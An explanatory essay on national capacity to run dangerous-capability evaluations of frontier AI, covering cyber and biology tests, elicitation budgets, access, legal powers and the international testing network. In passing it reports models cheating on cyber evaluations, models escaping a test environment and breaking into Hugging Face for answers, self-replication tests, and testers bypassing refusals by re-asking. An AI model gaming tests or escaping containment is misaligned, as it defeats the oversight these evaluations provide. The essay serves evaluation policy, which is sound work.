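# Should the capacity to evaluate frontier AI models be spread across many countries?

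## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what could be spread?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. Since 2023 a few governments, above all the British and the American, have employed specialists to run these tests. Companies in a handful of countries build the models and people nearly everywhere use them, so most governments depend on tests that somebody else runs, or on what the companies themselves report.

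State testing grew up around the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. The government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In the declaration signed at the summit, governments associated the special dangers with models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By AISI's count, 28 countries signed the declaration, including China and the United States, while eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

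The United States announced an institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Here, "institute" means any government body whose job is to evaluate advanced AI, since official names vary and keep changing. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). None of the three early institutes had regulatory powers, as Araujo and colleagues point out, so companies that showed them unreleased models did so voluntarily.

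Testers spend most of their time on three dangers. The first is cybersecurity, where a model that can break into computers could give every customer the abilities of a capable hacker. The second is biology and chemistry, where a model could give a would-be poisoner the help they would otherwise need from a trained colleague. The third is autonomous action, where a system pursues long tasks in ways people struggle to oversee. AISI tracks one extreme version of this, in which models copy themselves across the internet. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models it tested were fairly good at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but poor at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

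### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a useful example because the institute published enough detail in April 2026 for an outsider to follow the steps.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a specific route by which somebody could use the AI system to cause harm. Here, an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network directs the model to take over the rest. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, explains that evaluators cannot translate a score into a risk without a threat model. The institute would also like to decide in advance which result counts as crossing a capability threshold, a level at which somebody ought to act. Detailed threat models often need secret information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. This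 gives state testers an advantage over private ones, and presumably gives countries with large intelligence services an advantage over countries without them.

The evaluation also needs tasks for the model to attempt. Having the model attack a real company would cause the harm in question, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover.

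The tester then needs access to the model, and an ordinary customer account is not enough. AISI had pre-deployment access, meaning the developer's permission to test before release. AISI asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off the remaining protections, the means to fine-tune the model (train it further on the subject under test), and conversations with the developer's own testers. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, because an evaluation loses its value once the developer knows its contents.

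Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. For The Last Ones, AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how long it can keep working.

Scoring a simulated attack is simple because a program can count the steps a model completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Such counts still need checking, because in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

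A count means little without a human baseline. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but this is not based on timed attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that, for its suite of shorter hacking tasks, the institute has timed human experts on a little over a third and relies on expert guesses for the others. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few timings for these. The human baseline is therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks, which is the level the newest models have now reached.

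Someone then has to judge what the result means. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. It claimed no more than that, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. That restraint seems right. AISI also says it cannot infer much from the model's failure on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and hardly reached the industrial part.

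The last step is the report. AISI drafts the background, the methods and the form of the headline claims before it receives a model, partly to save time when a release is imminent and partly so that reviewers can object early enough to make a difference. The findings go out of date quickly. Weeks after the April post, AISI received a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

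### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is

When a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have given it poor instructions, clumsy tools or too little time. Weak elicitation therefore biases evaluations towards underestimating dangerous capabilities.

AISI and the security firm Irregular measured this effect by raising the token budgets on a set of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so a tester who stops at 2.5 million misses more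 than four such increases. In the post's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A government with a warning threshold of 20% would miss that model if it tested only at the lower budget.

The error also grows as models improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. The best models had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so testing with the smaller one understated both how capable models were and how fast they were improving. No model AISI tried finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

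A larger token budget does not always improve a model's performance. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks long runs help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so careful testers keep the two sets separate. In the cyber domain, though, unequal token budgets are a problem for any plan to have more countries test. If two institutes tested the same model, one with a twentieth of the other's token budget, the one with the smaller budget would get a lower score and the model would look less dangerous to it.

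### Question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The simulated network is an agent task, in which the model gets tools and a goal and acts over many steps. Smaller agent tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer.

Question sets are cheaper. A model answers hundreds of questions on a subject such as virology, and a second model marks the open-ended answers against a rubric written by experts. These tests can cover many topics in days, but they don't closely resemble real misuse, and AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that CAISI released in January 2026, described consistent practice as only beginning to emerge.

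In expert red-teaming, a specialist spends hours or days testing a model, either by working through the steps of a set scenario or by pursuing a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model will take it. The specialist notices things that a rubric would miss, but the results are narrow because testers usually try each scenario only once.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It comes closest to measuring what governments want to know about weapons, and the best public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading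 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory that included irrelevant reagents, but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

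Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. It also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the data after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

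The trial had too little statistical power to show that AI does not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were so low that, by their own calculation, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Elicitation matters here too, but it depends on how participants used the models. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. If the aim is to measure the threat from untrained amateurs, the trial should include their clumsy use of AI. But amateurs will get better at using these tools, and a determined group would practise.

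The trial also shows why institutes cannot run such studies on every new model. It took eight weeks in the laboratory and appeared about six months after it ended, and one of the companies released a new flagship model partway through. AISI's plan is to climb a ladder: automated tests first, done and written up within one or two weeks, then hands-on elicitation if these turn up something, and full red-teaming or an uplift study only for the most worrying cases. Uplift results then help to calibrate the cheap tests, by indicating what score on a question set should cause concern. Agreed methods for them hardly exist yet. CAISSI published a first draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's current term for AI.)

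### Skill, access and authority

People who discuss a country's "capacity" to evaluate frontier models tend to conflate the skill to test a model, access to it, and the authority to act on the results. Any one of these can be concentrated in one or two countries even if the others are not.

The capacity to evaluate models depends on skilled people, collections of tasks, and enough computing budget to run the tasks properly. Some of this is easy to spread. AISI gave away its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and Active Site, the Massachusetts research group behind the biology trial, ran it without needing a government agency. Other parts are harder to spread, such as AISI's best hacking tasks, which it keeps private. Sharing also carries a risk of common-cause error, because evaluators who run the same tasks on the same software can all make the same mistake.

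Whoever grants access can withdraw it. The American institute has access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. AISI has its own arrangements with developers. In 2026 Washington briefly stopped AISI from testing the most advanced American models, but this did not reduce its staff's expertise.

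A country that has the skill to evaluate models but no permission to test closed ones can still test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. NIST's institute assessed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in the spring and summer of 2026. AISI found that these two matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. A national team that worked only on open models would therefore learn about frontier hacking abilities about half a year late, but it could fine-tune the models freely without asking a company or foreign government.

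Authority is the power to make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model, and an evaluator does not gain it by testing. AISI described its evaluations in 2024 as giving governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", which leaves the decision to ministers. The EU's AI Office has this power because it regulates AI across the EU market. In the United States, testing is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finished its testing framework the month before but had not published it.

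Authority is in one way the easiest of these to spread, since most states can already restrict what companies sell on their territory. A government could use another country's test results and still make its own decision, which medicines regulators call reliance. But it can rely only on what the tester shares, and institutes withhold much of what they find because their results contain sensitive material. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the American testing body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

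## Which countries can run dangerous-capability evaluations, and what does it take?

The British and American institutes already test unreleased models from the leading companies for dangerous capabilities. In a joint exercise in 2025, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran cyber capability tests, though only on models that anyone could download and with tasks that others had written. Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea did other parts of the exercise. How much any of them could do alone depends on seven inputs: research engineers, specialists in cybersecurity and biology, classified knowledge of threats, secure computing, laboratories, money, and access to models. Money can buy some of the other inputs within months but is little help in getting others.

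### What an institute needs, and how scarce it is

Research engineers are probably the scarcest input after access to the models. They build the test environments, connect the model to its tools and read long records of what it did, and the companies whose models they test want to hire the same people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI recruited them while paying less than the private sector, and warns against stretching them too thin. Being in London helps AISI recruit, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and a researcher can join the government without moving. A government with no AI industry nearby would have to train its engineers or attract them from abroad.

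Such a team can also shrink quickly. The US government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and ABC News reported other departures.

Specialists in the dangerous subjects are less scarce, at least in cybersecurity, where most governments employ some and private firms employ many more. But hard tasks need very experienced people to write them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 hacking tasks, of which 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice and 19 suit a practitioner. Only 8 call for an expert with at least ten years in the field, and those 8 best distinguish the newest models from one another. Biology is harder to staff because a useful adviser must know how attempts to grow a virus go wrong and be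 legally able to discuss this with the people writing the test.

Governments cannot buy classified knowledge of threats on the open market. AISI's interim director was previously Chief AI Officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and its policy teams include people from the national security services. Countries in close intelligence partnerships can get some of this knowledge from their partners. Others would have to build their threat models from public sources. This is probably less of a handicap for hacking, where researchers publish many of the weaknesses they find, than for weapons.

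Secure computing requires hardware and containment, and containment is the harder part. When an institute tests a closed model, the model usually runs on the developer's machines and the tester sends it work. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which matters more when its researchers run open-weight models themselves, retrain them or study their internal workings. Containment is difficult because a cyber test gives tools to a model that may be good at hacking, along with a task that calls for using them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such a test through an unknown flaw in the testing infrastructure, then broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. A new institute with a handful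 of engineers could easily make the same mistake.

The tester also has to protect whatever the developer shares. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends common names for levels of access. A black-box tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, a white-box tester can inspect its parameters, and grey-box access lies in between. The more access a tester has, the more a spy would gain by breaking into its office. RUSI argues that security worries should not stop safety-critical evaluations, but a company deciding whether to admit a tenth national institute might give security more weight.

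Laboratories are needed only for uplift studies and similar work in biology and chemistry. Any country with a research university has laboratory benches, but few can supervise large numbers of beginners safely, as Hong and colleagues did in Boston, and recruit enough of them to detect a modest effect. Britain plans to spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab's stated purpose is to detect and track biological threats, so it should not be counted as a laboratory for uplift studies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, are to support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

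AISI receives £66 million a year, and the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for it in October 2026. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's money also pays for grants and for research on keeping AI systems under control, so testing alone costs less than its full budget. Most rich countries could afford either sum. CAISSI has testing agreements with five leading developers despite its small budget, which suggests that a company's home government has an advantage other countries could not match by spending more.

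The remaining requirement is access to unreleased closed models, which only a few companies can grant. The US government interrupted even AISI's access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

### What one automated test costs

Computing is the easiest of these inputs to price. The national institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which published the settings of its third joint exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the cyber testers used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks of professional difficulty, and InterCode has 79 tasks that were easier for the models. The testers gave each model 10 attempts at every task, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The most that one model could use on Cybench was therefore

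40 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million tokens = 1 billion tokens.

AISI reported in July 2026 that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, a billion tokens, the most Cybench would need, would cost about $850 on either Opus model, $460 on GLM-5.2 and $12 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

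| Test of one model | Most tokens it could use | Cost on Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Cost on GLM-5.2 | Cost on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 10 attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | 1 billion | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| Cybench and InterCode at the same settings | 3 billion | $2,500 | $1,400 | $35 |
| Both benchmarks with every variation in the exercise | 33 billion | $28,000 | $15,000 | $390 |
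| Cybench with 50 million tokens per attempt | 20 billion | $17,000 | $9,200 | $240 |

The third row assumes that one team repeats the whole test under each changed condition. The testers tried four other settings of temperature (how randomly the model picks its next word), a doubled token limit, two rewritten sets of instructions, and removing each of two kinds of tool. Including the basic test and counting the doubled limit twice, that is 11 times the work of the basic test alone. Even so, $28,000 is less than 0.3% of CAISSI's yearly allocation.

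These prices are rough. Developers usually charge much less for text that a model rereads than for text it writes, so the average price per token depends on the mix of the two in each run. The newest closed models may also cost several times as much as Opus 4.6. At ten times the price, the basic Cybench test would still cost $8,500. The totals are upper limits, because a model stops once it solves a task.

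The better reason for caution is that the 2025 limit is now too low. AISI has moved to 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks, and private researchers also find that larger budgets improve results. In a Lyptus Research study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours of human work with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same gain, so every further gain costs twice as much as the one before. At a billion tokens per attempt, Cybench could use 400 billion tokens per model, or about $340,000 at Opus prices, which would be a significant expense for an institute that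 tested every new model that way. At present settings, the computing for an automated test costs less than one engineer's salary.

The larger demand is on people's time. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors to the exercise, counting a second strand of work on fraud and leaks of private information. People had to translate tasks, connect the models to the software and work out why runs had failed. On one benchmark, the agents met missing or damaged files in about half of the runs. The testers scanned the records automatically for several kinds of failure on only one of the two benchmarks, citing lack of time. Public benchmarks also take less work than private ones, because someone else has already written the tasks. But a model may have seen the solutions during training, so an institute that wants dependable results must write private tasks and keep replacing them.

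### Who has done what

The third exercise is also the best public evidence of what the smaller institutes can do. AISI led the cyber strand and, with the AI Office and Australia, ran the tests on two open-weight models. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also describes the office as one of three members that ran the cyber tests.

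Singapore led the strand on fraud and data leaks and ran its main tests on Moonshot, a Singaporean software package unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. France and South Korea ran their own variations. The tests checked whether an AI agent would refuse a harmful request or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. They measured how safely a model behaves, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures the most dangerous things it could do. Experience with one helps with the other, since both need software for running agents and people who can read the records. But a country that has done only the safety tests has not shown that it can bring out a model's full hacking ability.

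The Australian and European tests also relied on others' work. The American institute wrote the version of Cybench they used and the agents that attempted it, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. AISI proposed the code that connected the models to Inspect. So the AI Office and Australia have shown that they can run a shared cyber test and vary its settings. That is a real skill, but a much more common one than designing a simulated network like The Last Ones.

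The table below covers thirteen governments, counting the EU as one. The entries on joint work describe the 2025 exercise. A dash in the money column means neither the exercise's report nor the British and American documents contain a figure, though the government may well publish one elsewhere.

| Government | Money and staff | Tests | Access to models and legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff (2026) | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy; more than 30 models by 2026 | Tests before release by agreement; no list of models published; cannot compel access (2026) |
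| United States (CAISSI) | $10m a year (2026); staff — | Cyber tests of open and closed models (2026); has stopped publishing its research | Tests before release by agreement with five companies; testing voluntary (2026) |
| EU (AI Office) | About 140 staff of all kinds planned (2024) | Ran joint cyber tests on open-weight models (2025) | Can demand access to models and impose fines (since August 2026) |
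| France | — | Ran its own variations of the fraud and leak tests (2025) | AI Office holds the powers over general-purpose models |
| Germany | — | Took no part in its own name (2025) | AI Office holds the powers over general-purpose models |
| Japan | — | Helped lead the exercise; analysed results in Japanese (2025) | AI law of 2025 carries no penalties |
| South Korea | — | Ran its own variations of the fraud and leak tests; helped analyse the cyber results (2025) | General AI law in force since January 2026 |
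| Singapore | — | Ran the main fraud and leak tests (2025) | No general AI law (2025) |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (announced 2024) | Helped analyse the cyber results (2025) | No general AI law (2025) |
| Australia | A$29.9m (announced 2025) | Ran joint cyber tests on open-weight models (2025) | No general AI law (2025) |
| India | — | Took no part in its own name (2025) | No general AI law (2025) |
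| Kenya | — | Wrote ten fraud tasks; helped analyse the cyber results (2025) | No general AI law (2025) |
| China | — | Took no part (2025) | Many public chatbots need a security assessment and registration before launch (rules of 2023) |

A country's wealth is a poor predictor of its entry in the column on tests. Kenya is far poorer than Germany, yet it wrote tasks and analysed hacking results, while Germany took part only through the EU. None of the joint work covered biology or chemistry, so it doesn't show whether any of the smaller institutes could test for weapons risks.

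The legal column also needs careful reading. China has more power over its developers than Britain or the United States has shown over theirs, and it is home to several of the best open-weight models. But the security assessments under its 2023 rules mainly concern forbidden content, so they provide little evidence of whether Chinese officials can test models for hacking or weapons capabilities. A dash or blank for access doesn't mean that a country has none. Anthropic, for example, signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, although a memorandum does not guarantee early access to each new model.

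Other governments want to learn how to run these evaluations. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, among others. Kendall said AISI's test of Mythos Preview had drawn strong interest from abroad. This interest is useful because teams learn much of the skill from one another by working together, and several national institutes already use Inspect.

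### Asking for access and demanding it

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. The British science and technology department, which houses the institute, reported in July that AISI had reached access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check how complete that access is. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had supplied their latest models before release, a minister replied in January 2026 that the government gives no running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

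In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their release. The MPs praised AISI's work but argued that companies' goodwill does not guarantee early access or prompt incident reports, and does not resolve disagreements between a company and the government about a danger. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an earlier case of this kind, raised by a member of the House of Lords, who said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

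The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government has been less eager, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually form part of its approach.

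There is a case for keeping developers' cooperation with AISI voluntary. AISI needs more from a developer than a copy of the model, and a company threatened with a fine may supply only what the law requires. A British statute would also have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and would comply mainly in order to sell in Britain. But a company's goodwill is least reliable when a test threatens to delay a profitable release, which is when the public most needs the test. A legal power held in reserve could help even if AISI seldom used it, provided that it did not damage everyday cooperation. It is hard to predict how developers would respond.

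The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to carry such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Suppliers of these models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

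Several articles of the Act then give the Commission powers to check:

- **Article 91** allows it to demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company has complied or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
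- **Article 93** allows it to require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a refusal to give access.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, have been in force since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the duties.

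The Commission's powers concern models that a company places on the EU market, so they are strongest once a model is on sale and weaker before release, when AISI's voluntary access is strongest. A model that a developer uses only internally, or offers only to selected American partners, may fall outside them. A demand for access must also state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. These requirements are reasonable protection for a company, but they may slow testing, whereas AISI tries to finish its automated tests within a week or two, often just before a release. The EU can act on a bad result in a way that AISI cannot, but it may get the result later.

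It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. In 2024 the Commission planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office has many other duties under the Act. AISI has more than 100 technical staff for research and testing alone. The office may have grown since, and its part in the 2025 exercise shows that it employs people who can run cyber tests properly. With the staff planned in 2024, though, it could probably examine a few worrying models in depth but not every new release. The power to appoint outside experts could make up some of the difference, and would let the EU use the skills of private firms or other countries' institutes while keeping its authority to decide.

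### Testing models that anyone can download

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent or a legal order. It can download the model or rent time on a copy that a hosting company runs. With its own copy, it can do everything that AISI has to negotiate for with a closed model, and the developer never sees the tests. Even without retraining, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only a few of AISI's hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

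The difference between a customer and a trusted tester is much larger for closed models than for open-weight ones. When CAISI (2026), as the American institute was then called, tested American closed models, it switched off the protective systems around them to measure the most they could do. With an open-weight model, Kenya's institute could test the same thing as AISI, and if their scores differed, they would know the difference came from their methods. Open-weight models are therefore good for new teams to practise on and for established teams to check each other.

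The information comes late, though. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, based on the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the 70 short tasks, a gap of 4 months. Each task allowed 5 attempts, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In the simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of nearly 7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the best models at hacking at the time. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks it selected itself and estimated a gap of about 5.7 months, within AISI's range.

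The gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both of AISI's estimates are uncertain. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gives the longer figure less weight. It tested only hacking, so open-weight models could be further behind or closer in biology.

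In a more recent test, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before the date the company had set for publishing its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April post, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind, again within the range. Kimi K3 compared less well on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

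These averages can hide sudden jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026 with some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and the institute cautions that its estimate cannot predict when open models will make the same jump. A national team that tested GLM-5.2 in June would have learned roughly what AISI could have learned from Opus 4.6 in February, and almost nothing about Mythos Preview, by then the more urgent concern.

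A government that tests open-weight models can also do less about the results. Once the parameters are public, nobody can recall them, add monitoring or ban a dangerous user, so Article 93's power to withdraw a model would do little about the copies already in circulation. A warning can still help the people who defend hospitals, banks and power companies repair weaknesses before attackers start to use the model. A tester with early access to closed models can warn them four to seven months before similar abilities are free to download, while a tester limited to open models can only confirm that the abilities have arrived.

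## What have the national institutes done together?

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member that is not rich. China and India are not members, and Germany takes part only through the EU.

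The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes a "forum" with four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In the fourth area, the members hoped to "increase the capacity for a diverse range of actors to participate", the closest they came to promising to spread the ability to evaluate models. Most of their plans include a qualification such as "as appropriate". No member has to test a model or share a result, and the Network has no power over developers.

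The Network also cannot restrain its members. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, but later reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then Britain was the Network's coordinator.

### The dropped word "safety"

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator at the same time. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers attributed the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of building trust. They did not explain why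 "safety" was dropped, though the trade press noticed the omission at once, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

The American government did not explain the new name either, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of taking part in the Network as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The most likely reason for the change is that the Network's two strongest members, the British and American institutes, had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025. Canada, Japan and Singapore still use the word in the names of their institutes.

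The new name arguably fits the Network's record better than the old one, because its joint tests were always mainly about method. The members ran three joint exercises in the eight months to July 2025 and have since concentrated on written guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members as at the launch and mentions no fourth exercise.

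| Date | Models | Who ran the tests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United Kingdom, United States, Singapore | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Responses to harmful requests in 10 languages |
| July 2025, first strand | One open-weight and one closed model, both anonymous | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in 9 languages |
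| July 2025, second strand | Two open-weight models, both anonymous | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia | Agents attempting hacking tasks |

### Three teams and one maths test

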